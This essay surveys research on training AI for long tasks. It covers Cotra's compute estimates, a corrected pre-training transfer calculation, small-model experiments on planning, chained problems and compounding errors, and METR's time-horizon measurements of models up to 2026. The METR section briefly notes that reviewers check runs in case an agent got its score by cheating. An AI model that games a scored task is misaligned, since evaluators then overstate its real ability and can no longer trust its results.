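- A long decision may consist of short steps of reasoning, which a model could learn separately.
- Some methods learned on short tasks also work on long ones, as column addition does.
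- The long part of a task may be easy to learn. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although games last about twenty. Its strategy over a whole game was mediocre, but it won because it was so good at fighting.

Real training would mix tasks of different lengths, and the average length depends heavily on how many are long. If 1% of the data points take a year each, the average is at least 3.65 days, even if the rest take a second each. Cotra also considered a mixture in which each kind of task is ten times longer than the last, from one second up to 32 years. If the shortest kind gets 80% of the data, the next gets 80% of what remains, and so on, the average is 15 minutes. If the share is 20%, the average is 4.4 years. The difference between her short and long cases therefore depends partly on how much long practice a model needs once it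 has had plenty of short practice.

Training can include many long tasks even if the average task is short. Suppose one data point in a million is a day-long task and the rest take a second. The average is about 1.1 seconds, but a training run with 10¹³ data points would include 10 million day-long tasks.

According to a post on the blog Cold Takes, developers are unlikely to build transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks. The post says narrow systems will probably prove useful first, which would attract money and make it easier to collect data on how people work with AI. If so, the long case is better seen as a cautious estimate of the cost than as a prediction of what developers will do.

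### How much pre-training might save

In 2021 a commenter on Cotra's work estimated how much pre-training on short tasks could reduce the training needed on long ones. The commenter used the scaling law that Hernandez and colleagues had just found for transfer from English text to Python.

Let the compute needed to train on 10¹³ short data points be 1 unit. The commenter assumed the long task had a horizon 10⁷ times longer. If the short task takes a second, the long one takes nearly four months. Learning the long task from scratch with the same number of data points would take 10⁷ units.

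The alternative is to pre-train a larger model on short tasks so that it needs fewer long ones. If the model is c times larger, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Pre-training costs c^1.8, because the model needs c^0.8 times as much data and costs c times as much to run.
2. Transfer has to stand in for nearly all of the 10¹³ long data points, so 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · (3 × 10¹⁴ · c)^0.38 = 10¹³. Solving this gives the number of long tasks the model still needs, D_F = 7.74 × 10¹⁷ · c^−2.1.
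3. Each long task costs 10⁷ times as much as a short one, so these tasks cost 10⁷ · D_F / 10¹³ = 7.74 × 10¹¹ · c^−2.1.

The total is

cost = c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10¹¹ · c^−2.1

A larger model makes the first term bigger and the second smaller. The total is lowest, at about 6 × 10⁵, when c is about 1,163. That is roughly one-sixteenth of the total for training from scratch. The model would need about 280 billion long tasks instead of 10 trillion. The commenter had already expected pre-training to save about this much, so the result hardly changed their forecast.

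However, the third step ignores the fact that a model 1,163 times larger needs 1,163 times as much compute for each long task, just as it does during pre-training. The second term should therefore be 7.74 × 10¹¹ · c^−1.1. With this correction, the lowest total is more than 4 × 10⁷, over four times the total for training from scratch. A developer would do better to keep the model at its original size, where the law suggests that transfer would replace about an eighth of the long tasks.

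The table shows how much the answer depends on the transfer law. The 16-fold saving is the commenter's figure, and the others are recalculated. The second row uses the coefficients for text mixed with other code. The third changes β, the exponent for model size, and adjusts k so that a billion-parameter model gets the same transfer as in the first row.

| Transfer law | Saving by the 2021 method | Saving after the correction |
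|---|---|---|
| Text to Python (k = 19,000, α = 0.18, β = 0.38) | 16-fold (c ≈ 1,163) | None from a much larger model |
| Text and other code to Python (k = 210,000, α = 0.096, β = 0.38) | 33-fold (c ≈ 900) | 2.5-fold (c ≈ 3,500) |
| Text to Python, but with β = 0.5 | 3,000-fold (c ≈ 70) | 360-fold (c ≈ 200) |

Raising β from 0.38 to 0.5 turns a loss into a 360-fold saving. The effect is large because Cotra's model has 300,000 times as many parameters as a billion-parameter one, even before multiplying by c. Nobody knows β for long projects, so we can't tell from this calculation whether pre-training would make the long case feasible.

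The commenter acknowledged that there was no reason to expect k, α and β to be the same for a transformative task as for Python, and that other values could change the conclusion completely. They also said it was unclear whether the law would hold for such large models. With c at 1,163, the model would be more than 100 million times larger than any that Hernandez and colleagues trained. The commenter had other reasons for favouring the short and medium cases.

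The calculation also assumes that one attempt at a four-month project teaches a model as much as one character of Python. An attempt might teach much more, especially if it includes feedback along the way, or much less, if the model learns only that the project failed.

The estimate also depends on the form of the law. Under the one used here, a developer can reduce the number of long tasks needed as far as they like by making the model larger. In the formula Barnett used, a transfer gap, G, remains even after unlimited pre-training. To get within ε of the lowest possible error, the model needs at least (G/ε)^(1/β) examples of the task itself, where β is Barnett's exponent for fine-tuning data. If the gap is large for long projects, more pre-training would soon stop helping.

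Experience with reasoning models suggests that transfer can be far greater than the Python law implies. DeepSeek used RL to train R1 on far fewer than a million mathematics problems, with several attempts at each, compared with the 280 billion tasks in the 2021 calculation. But those problems were short, their answers were easy to check, and R1 fell far short of what Cotra meant by transformative.

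### Cost isn't simply proportional to horizon

In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to H. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested a version of this assumption in a deliberately simple setting, where an agent saw handwritten digits one at a time and got a reward for each one it named correctly.

Since the reward came immediately, the real horizon was one step. Hilton and colleagues lengthened it artificially by making the training algorithm credit each reward to earlier answers too. With a horizon of 100, correctly naming a 7 also reinforces roughly the last hundred answers, even though they didn't affect that reward. This adds noise, so the agent has to see more digits for it to average out.

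They varied the horizon, h, from 1 to 256 and counted how many digits the agent needed to see before it was right 99% of the time. The results closely followed a straight line that doesn't pass through zero:

digits needed = a + b · h

The first part, a, is the amount of training the task would need with almost no horizon. The second part grows in proportion to the horizon. Both depend on the model's size and on how well it has to perform.

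For example, suppose a is 1 million and b is 10,000. With a horizon of 1, the agent needs 1.01 million digits. With a horizon of 100, it needs 2 million, so a horizon 100 times longer requires only about twice as many digits. With a horizon of 10,000, it needs 101 million, and beyond that the number needed is nearly proportional to the horizon. Multiplying the number of digits needed for a short task by the horizon would therefore greatly overestimate the number needed for a long one.

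Hilton and colleagues derived the same form mathematically. They showed that the noise in each training update has two parts, one from the task and one from giving credit to the wrong actions. The second part is zero when h is 1 and then grows almost in proportion to h. If the noise doubles, the developer can compensate by using twice as many examples per update.

The fit was worse for short horizons and larger models. At very short horizons, agents needed fewer digits as the horizon grew, which Hilton and colleagues thought was probably due to poorly chosen training settings. They also didn't know whether the fixed part, a, is small enough to ignore for any realistic tasks.

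This is good evidence that a longer horizon need not multiply all of the training needed, but the experiment left out most of what makes long projects hard. The agent's answers had no effect on which digit came next, so it never had to explore or deal with the consequences of a mistake. It also got feedback on every answer, whereas an agent running a factory might wait months. Cotra's effective horizon length is meant to include the extra training required when feedback is rare and noisy, so the full multiplier for a real project could be larger than one based on the horizon alone.

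The amount of training needed varies a lot between tasks. To use computation efficiently, Hilton and colleagues had to train a model of a given size about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digit task with a horizon of 1. They suggest that longer horizons may explain much of the difference. But they trained all of these models from scratch, and they expected models with useful pre-training to need less experience.

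### Which parts of the forecast failed

Cotra combined her estimates of training cost with forecasts of how much computation developers could afford, and got a median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats even the 2040s as late.

Alexander attributes the error in Cotra's forecast mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200% a year. Her main source for the estimate was a study of image classifiers, and she said she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but she overlooked that developers would also run training for longer.

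Together, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation, which counts both more hardware and better methods, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. When another analyst put the measured rates into a 2023 update of her model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. As Millidge argues, some of this progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. If developers aimed that data at particular skills, the same rate of progress may not apply to long projects.

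Alexander thinks the choice of horizon made little difference. The highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so the average forecast barely changes if one keeps only the case with a brain-sized model and a horizon of hours to days. But someone who was sure of either extreme would get a very different date, because the medians of the short-horizon and long-horizon cases differ by a factor of 10⁷. Effective computation would take almost 13 years to grow that much at Cotra's rate, or almost 7 at the measured rate, if growth could continue for that long.

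Alexander also argues that the short case has already failed, because models can do most tasks that take a person seconds and this hasn't produced general AI. He thinks horizons of years are unlikely too, since people can usually divide a long project into parts that take less than a year. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each training signal, not the length of the tasks the finished model can do. In her short case, a model gets nearly all its training from quick feedback and still learns to handle much longer work. Ruling that out would require showing that skills learned from short tasks fail on long ones.

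## Whether skill at short tasks extends to long ones

Small error rates compound over a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task a model can manage as a result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, the longest task it completes with probability s has about

H = ln s / ln p

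steps. At even odds, that means about 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step and about 693 with 99.9%. A user who wants the model to succeed 80% of the time has to keep tasks to 22 steps at 99% accuracy and 223 steps at 99.9%.

These two models would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps, even though one can handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. For a model to have an even chance of completing 128 steps instead of 64, its per-step accuracy has to rise from 98.92% to 99.46%. The next doubling takes 99.73%, and the one after that 99.86%, so each gain is half the size of the last. But each doubling also requires halving the error rate, and the formula doesn't show how hard that is.

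Learning to repair mistakes can lengthen the tasks a model can complete as much as learning to avoid them. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting mistake. The number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without a lasting mistake then rises from 69 to 693.

Repairs also take time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task that needs 20 operations into one that takes 80, so a run may be long because the agent keeps failing, not because the task is demanding. Some mistakes can't be repaired. In one run that the paper describes, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside its own workspace: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A message can't be taken back once the recipient has read it, whereas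 a fruitless search only wastes a few seconds.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a task when they don't have to plan. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning.

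Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to still be correct after 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%, so accuracy per turn must have fallen as the task went on.

Accuracy may have fallen over many turns because the text grew longer, or because the model's earlier mistakes stayed in its context. To test these causes separately, the researchers changed the earlier answers. When all of them were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. Larger models handled long texts better but were just as vulnerable to their own mistakes.

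This makes sense for a system that learned by predicting text, because a page of bad arithmetic is likely to be followed by more bad arithmetic. It also supports the earlier worry that people's writing gives a model little practice at recovering from its own errors.

Reasoning largely kept earlier mistakes from making later ones more likely. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that it may have helped that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. For models that didn't reason, removing the history also helped, but telling them to check their work only partly fixed the problem.

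Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, the leading models of 2025 managed 2,176 (GPT-5), 432 (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 120 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) at 80% accuracy. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 steps. A task in which every step depends on the last might be harder, because numbers can be added in any order.

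Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes led to further mistakes in more realistic tests as well, including household tasks and online shopping. But they describe success at running totals as necessary, not sufficient, for long real-world tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that agents that do well on short and medium tasks often fail on long ones whose actions depend on each other. The running-total tests show that some of these failures may come from carrying out a plan badly, but they don't measure how well a model can make one.

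### Plans in a world where all the data is known

If a leading model carries out a long plan, it may have combined short skills, or its pre-training data may have contained thousands of similar plans. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty by generating their own data and training small models on it from scratch.

The data describes three crafting worlds, about alchemy, farming and electronics. In one task, the model has to make a Star Elixir, which requires a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix, and it has neither. A Ruby Matrix requires Nymph Gel and Quartz Solution, which it also lacks, but it can make Nymph Gel from two materials in its inventory. The inventory also contains useless items, and the prompt doesn't include the recipes, so the model has to rely on recipes it learned in training. Making the elixir took 15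 actions.

Men and colleagues classed tasks as short (1 to 5 steps), middle (6 to 8) or long (9 or more). The test tasks used familiar items in new combinations, and models could take up to 20 actions per attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks that models solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training data | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short examples | 93.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
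| All short examples and 5% of the middle ones | 93.8 | 51.9 | 1.3 |
| All short and middle examples and 5% of the long ones | 91.3 | 47.3 | 11.5 |
| All short and middle examples and half of the long ones | 98.5 | 90.0 | 78.5 |

The model trained only on short tasks could make almost anything that took five steps or fewer but almost nothing that took six. Compounding errors can't explain the drop. The model succeeded in 89.8% of short tasks, which suggests about 96.5% accuracy per step. At that rate it should have succeeded in nearly four-fifths of seven-step tasks, but it succeeded in 0.4%. It had learned the recipes but couldn't put together a plan longer than those it was trained on.

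Skill at short and middle-length tasks also did not extend very far to long ones. A model trained on all the short and middle examples, but no long ones, solved 2.7% of long tasks. Adding 5% of the long examples raised this to 11.5%, and adding half of them raised it to 78.5%. Oddly, adding the first 5% also lowered the average success rate on middle tasks from 87.7% to 41.6%. Results that vary this much may depend partly on chance, so the 11.5% is best treated as a rough figure. But the difference between 11.5% and 78.5% is much too large to be due to chance.

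The form of the training examples also mattered. Some models learned only which action came next, while others learned to write out the goal, the recipe, what was missing and what to make first. Writing this out raised the average success rate by 9.4 percentage points on short tasks (from 89.5% to 98.9%), 39 points on medium-length tasks and 46 points on long ones. Models that learned only the actions learned the training examples faster but did much worse on new combinations.

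Flawed examples did far more damage to long plans than to short ones. In these examples, the model skipped the recipes and picked materials from the inventory, often getting nothing. When half of the styles of example in the training data were flawed in this way, models still succeeded on 68.1% of short tasks but only 0.9% of long ones. When two-thirds were flawed, they succeeded on no long tasks. The total amount of data stayed the same, so these models also saw fewer good examples. Even so, the result is a reason for concern about learning to plan from the web, which contains many bad plans.

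### When later training can help

Men and colleagues then examined how much of this damage RL could undo. They trained the models on alchemy tasks of one length at a time, rewarded them only for making the right item, and tested them in all three worlds. The table shows average success rates (%) across short, middle and long tasks.

| Examples in pre-training | Before RL | After RL on short tasks | After RL on middle tasks | After RL on long tasks |
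|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Half flawed | 26.1 | 36.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Two-thirds flawed | 15.2 | 22.6 | 14.9 | 13.6 |

They divide these results into three regions:

- RL is unnecessary when the model already plans well. The good examples had taught it a sound way of planning, and Men and colleagues think RL makes changes too small to teach specific recipes that the model doesn't know.
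- RL is effective when the model plans well some of the time. Good planning earns more rewards than guessing, so RL makes it more common.
- RL is unsupported when good plans are rare and the tasks are long. Nearly every attempt fails, and even a failed attempt contains some good actions. A reward for the final result can't separate these from the bad ones.

The boundary depends on the training method. Men and colleagues also had a stronger "teacher" model grade every word of the student's attempts. This raised the weakest model from 15.2% to about 34%, whatever the length of the training tasks. But the teacher could already do those tasks. When it had learned different recipes from the student's, its grading damaged the student's existing knowledge without fully replacing it. A laboratory can use this method to pass on an ability that some model already has, but it would have no teacher for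 a project longer than any model can manage.

These regions help explain the disagreement about RL, because the same RL can look powerful or useless depending on what the model learned beforehand.

### Changing only the length

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) kept the rules and the reasoning the same and changed only the number of actions, which in Sudoku they could do by leaving more cells empty. They found that length alone was enough to make reinforcement learning severely unstable. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a note on the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, and its performance could collapse completely.

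Kim and colleagues blame two familiar difficulties. First, successes become too rare to learn from. A model that fills each cell correctly 80% of the time completes a 5-cell puzzle in about a third of its attempts, but a 45-cell puzzle only about once in 23,000. Second, a failed attempt counts against all 45 actions, even if 44 of them were right.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) found the same shortage of useful feedback in its Sudoku experiments. As the minimum number of actions rose from 5 to 10 to 15, rewards became rarer and differed less between attempts. Under ordinary RL, the model also took more and more unnecessary turns.

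How quickly the problem grows with length is less clear. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the random variation in final rewards can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit, argues that no single multiplier based on length applies everywhere, because the variation also depends on the model's behaviour and on how the training method corrects for it. Noise grew more slowly in the digit experiment by Hilton and colleagues, roughly in proportion to the horizon.

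Kim and colleagues stabilised training by reducing the number of decisions the model had to make. They let it combine several actions into one, such as filling three Sudoku cells at once, or gave it subgoals, such as completing one block of the puzzle. The plain-language summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports better results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

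Models trained on these shortened versions also did better on longer tasks than any they had practised. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a third-party summary, describes a model that trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells and could then solve puzzles with 45, but didn't learn solving techniques that the training puzzles never required.

### Chaining short problems together

Long training tasks are scarce, but researchers can build them from short ones. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) joins school mathematics problems so that each answer becomes a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10. Another girl wants a wallet that costs ten times as much, and after counting her savings and gifts she is $5 short. The 5 then becomes the number of pages in each letter a man writes to two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. The model gets a reward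 only if the last number is right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. For comparison, they trained other copies on only single problems or only chains of five, using the same amount of computing. The table shows the percentage of chains each version solved. The second column shows the percentage expected if the original model solved every problem in a chain as reliably as a single one.

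| Problems in the chain | Expected from single problems | Before RL | RL on single problems | RL on chains of five | RL on gradually longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 68.5 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 56.7 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 38.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
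| 7 | 26.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

The original model did much worse on chains than its accuracy on single problems would suggest, and making it better at single problems hardly helped. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a term to the usual formula:

sⱼ = p · σⱼ · sⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the chance that everything is still right after j problems, p is the accuracy on a single problem, and σⱼ stands for any extra skill a chain of that length requires, such as keeping track of earlier answers. If chains required no extra skill, σ would always be 1. Based on the figures in the table, σ₂ was about 0.51 before training and 0.79 after training on gradually longer chains. However, σ also reflects any difficulty that chaining adds to the problems themselves. For example, a question about a 437-page letter may be harder to picture than one about a 5-page letter.

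Gradual lengthening worked because training at each stage prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of up to three, the model solved 15.6% of chains of four, up from 6.7% at the start, so it had more successes to learn from. Motwani and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length when training uses full-length chains from the start, but only polynomially when the chains lengthen gradually. The order also mattered, since a copy trained on all five lengths in random order solved only 12.7% of chains of two, far fewer than before training.

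The gains extended to chains up to three problems longer than any in training, but they were small there. With 128 attempts per chain, the trained model still clearly outperformed the original on chains of six to eight problems. Motwani and colleagues see this as evidence of a new ability, but as with other comparisons of this kind, training could instead have made the model succeed more often at something it could already do very rarely.

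Some of the benefit carried over to other tests. The model's score on AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics contest, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary RL on single problems. Its score on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary RL lowered it to 12.4%. The model gained 3 points on questions about long documents and lost 1 on geometry. Practice at keeping track of intermediate results evidently helps with several kinds of reasoning, but a model that solves only a tenth of contest problems is clearly not a long-term planner.

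Larger models also lose accuracy when researchers chain problems together. *R-Horizon* reports that even the most advanced reasoning models it tested did significantly worse on chained problems, partly because they spent too much of their reasoning on the early ones.

### Learning to look ahead

Fine-tuning on examples is one way to try to teach a model to imagine what will happen before it acts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found that this mostly taught a 2-billion-parameter model to write convincing predictions that were often wrong. They call this the "format-capability gap".

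The researchers suspected that the model needed to learn prediction earlier, during mid-training, the stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. They trained two copies of the model on the same roughly 200 billion tokens of records of agents at work. For one copy, they inserted summaries of what would happen next and how likely the agent was to succeed. They then fine-tuned both copies, either on ordinary examples or on examples with explicit predictions. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on questions that required searching Wikipedia.

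| Later training | No predictions in mid-training | Predictions in mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 38.2 | 39.9 |
| Examples with predictions | 37.4 | 41.8 |
| Ordinary examples, then RL | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| Examples with predictions, then RL | 47.0 | 49.1 |

After the earlier preparation, learning to write predictions raised the score both before and after RL. Without that preparation, it lowered the score slightly before RL and raised it slightly afterwards. The best version, which also got rewards for accurate predictions and realistic confidence, reached 50.6%.

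This fits the view that later training brings out abilities more easily than it creates them, but the evidence is fairly weak. The differences are a few points, and smaller still in mathematics, where the model with mid-training scored 28.4% after ordinary RL and the model without it scored 28.0%. Another method, which taught the model without mid-training about the consequences of actions, reached 48.4% on search and 28.6% in mathematics, so mid-training isn't the only way to get most of the benefit. Search tasks were also limited to ten turns, so the experiment is better evidence of how to teach a model to look a few steps ahead than of whether it could follow a plan for weeks.

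### When short skills are enough

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under certain conditions, an agent that masters short tasks can master tasks of any length. They study agents that must reach a particular state, such as a position in a maze.

Imagine a walker who can find the best way to any place within one kilometre, wherever she starts on an island. She now wants to reach a lighthouse two kilometres away, and the best route crosses a bridge halfway. If she sets off for the lighthouse exactly as she would for the bridge, she will get there. Myers and colleagues call this property "planning invariance":

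π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

Here π is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, g is the final goal, and w is a waypoint on the best route to g. An agent with this property does no better when someone divides the route into stages for it.

The proof works by doubling. If the walker can reach everything within one kilometre, she can reach everything within two, then four, then eight. After ten doublings she can cross more than a thousand kilometres. To guarantee the property, Myers and colleagues have the agent choose actions using a measure of distance, d, that obeys

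d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

A detour never makes a journey shorter, but the distance between two points can depend on the direction of travel, such as when one way is uphill. Agents built on these assumptions generalised to more distant goals in simulations.

The theorem applies only if the walker can already make short journeys perfectly and can make them everywhere on the island. If she is less than perfect, her errors will compound over a longer journey. If part of the island is a swamp she has never entered, the proof doesn't cover routes that cross it. Without planning invariance, an agent can be perfect at one distance and fail at the next.

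Long projects often break the second condition because, as Ruthenis argues, they drift away from anything the agent has practised. The theorem also assumes that the agent can tell which waypoints lie on a good route, but a goal such as "restore the factory's output" doesn't indicate which ones do. An ordinary language model also has no built-in measure of distance, so it would have to learn something equivalent.

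### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Men and colleagues found that models trained on short plans failed completely at long ones, but Kim and colleagues found that models trained on shorter tasks often succeeded at longer ones. Both results can be right because their tasks get longer in different ways.

After 20 correct moves, a Sudoku puzzle with 45 empty cells has 25 left, like the puzzles the model has practised. The board shows everything the model needs, and the rule for choosing a move stays the same throughout. In the crafting worlds, a longer task also makes the first move harder. To choose the first two ingredients for a Star Elixir, the model has to work backwards through several layers of recipes, and a model that has seen only short plans has never worked back through that many. The chained mathematics problems fall in between. The order of work is given, but the model has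 to carry forward more and more results, and the skill it gained from training extended only slightly beyond the lengths it had practised.

The models also had different starting points. Kim and colleagues used a model that had already been through ordinary pre-training, which probably included many long sequences of steps, including solved puzzles. Men and colleagues made sure that theirs started with no exposure to such sequences. Their results suggest that this difference could matter considerably, since even a few long examples took a model from almost no success on long tasks to some. The few records of long projects on the web may therefore be enough to give pre-trained models some success on such projects, though not enough to make them reliable.

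This suggests combining the two approaches, roughly as *KLong* (2026) does. It first fine-tunes a model on pieces of very long attempts, then uses RL with a time limit that rises in stages. RL on whole tasks from the start is impractical because a complete attempt can take more than 12 hours.

More practice on long tasks isn't always better, however. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that training agents to reach distant goals can make them worse at reaching nearby ones. The effect was severe when agents learned by imitation and milder with reinforcement learning. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training on longer examples made agents more persistent, which helped when they had to recover from errors. But on an exercise with the text editor Vim, the agent trained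 on longer examples succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, while one trained on shorter examples succeeded in 5 and took about half as many turns. On another task, agents trained on longer examples often wrote a working program, then broke it while fixing a trivial flaw. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that a high turn limit helped with tasks involving several apps but made training unstable on a different test.

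### From small models to leading ones

Researchers can know exactly what a model has and hasn't seen only if they train it in a small artificial world. This let Men and colleagues rule out long examples in pre-training, which nobody can do for Claude or GPT-6. Their result shows that a model can know every step without being able to plan. Anyone who expects skills at short tasks to combine by themselves in a larger model therefore needs a reason to think larger models are different.

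The models in the experiments on crafting, Sudoku, chained mathematics and looking ahead were all small, and most had no more than 3 billion parameters. A leading model might do better. It has seen an enormous variety of plans in other fields, and a habit of working backwards from a goal might carry over from cookery to software. It also has far more parameters and extensive RL. Such differences can change results considerably. On running totals, for example, reasoning removed a weakness that larger size alone had not. Percentages from the small-model experiments, such as the 11.5% on long crafting tasks, therefore can't be used to forecast how a leading model will do.

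The tasks were also small. A "long" plan in the crafting worlds takes at most 20 actions, the recipes never change, and it is immediately clear when the model has made the right item. In a three-month project, circumstances change and people disagree about the goals. These differences could make real projects harder, but real projects also offer help that the crafting worlds lack, such as notes, colleagues and the chance to ask what a customer meant.

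Tests of complete agents are closer to real work but harder to interpret, because an agent may get better at long tasks through changes to the model or to the harness around it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists separating the two as a major unsolved problem. It also lists as unsettled whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale at all. To find out, researchers would need to repeat on larger models the experiment Men and colleagues ran on small ones, varying only the share of long examples in pre-training.

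## How long the tasks are that current models complete

Outsiders can't vary a leading model's pre-training, but they can measure the length of the tasks it can complete. METR has done so since March 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon has risen from seconds to most of a working day or more, and both sides of the argument about planning cite it.

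### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agent and asks them to work as fast as they can. The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take them seconds. One of the harder tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

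According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task length is 4 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get a valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

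An agent then attempts each task six times and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs, in case the agent got its score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. α sets how well the agent does overall, and β sets how much its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes, which is always shorter. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) quotes METR's first estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

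When a model has a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, its chances on individual tasks can vary widely. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts are too few to show that a model always succeeds, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of getting all six right. Even so, the spread suggests that something besides length determines which tasks a model can do. This fits Ruthenis's picture of a scattered set of solvable problems better than one in which small random errors accumulate at the same rate on all tasks.

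As Kwa pointed out, the horizon also isn't the time a model can run unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, partly because they often write a program in one go. A model also can't reach a 1,000-hour horizon by solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row, because METR would count that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The long tasks METR has in mind are ones like tracking down faults in a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

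METR times people who are new to the work, like freelancers on their first day. An employee who knows the code would often be much faster, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of that employee's work.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The table combines METR's estimates on its enlarged suite of 228 tasks with figures from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figures in the last row come from the newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

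| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 3 to 12 hours |
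| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | roughly 16 hours | |

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes on the earlier suite of 170 tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one. Since 2023, the doubling time for the best models' horizon was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. Counting only models since 2024, it was 89 days on the new suite. Over the whole period from 2019, it was about seven months on either suite.

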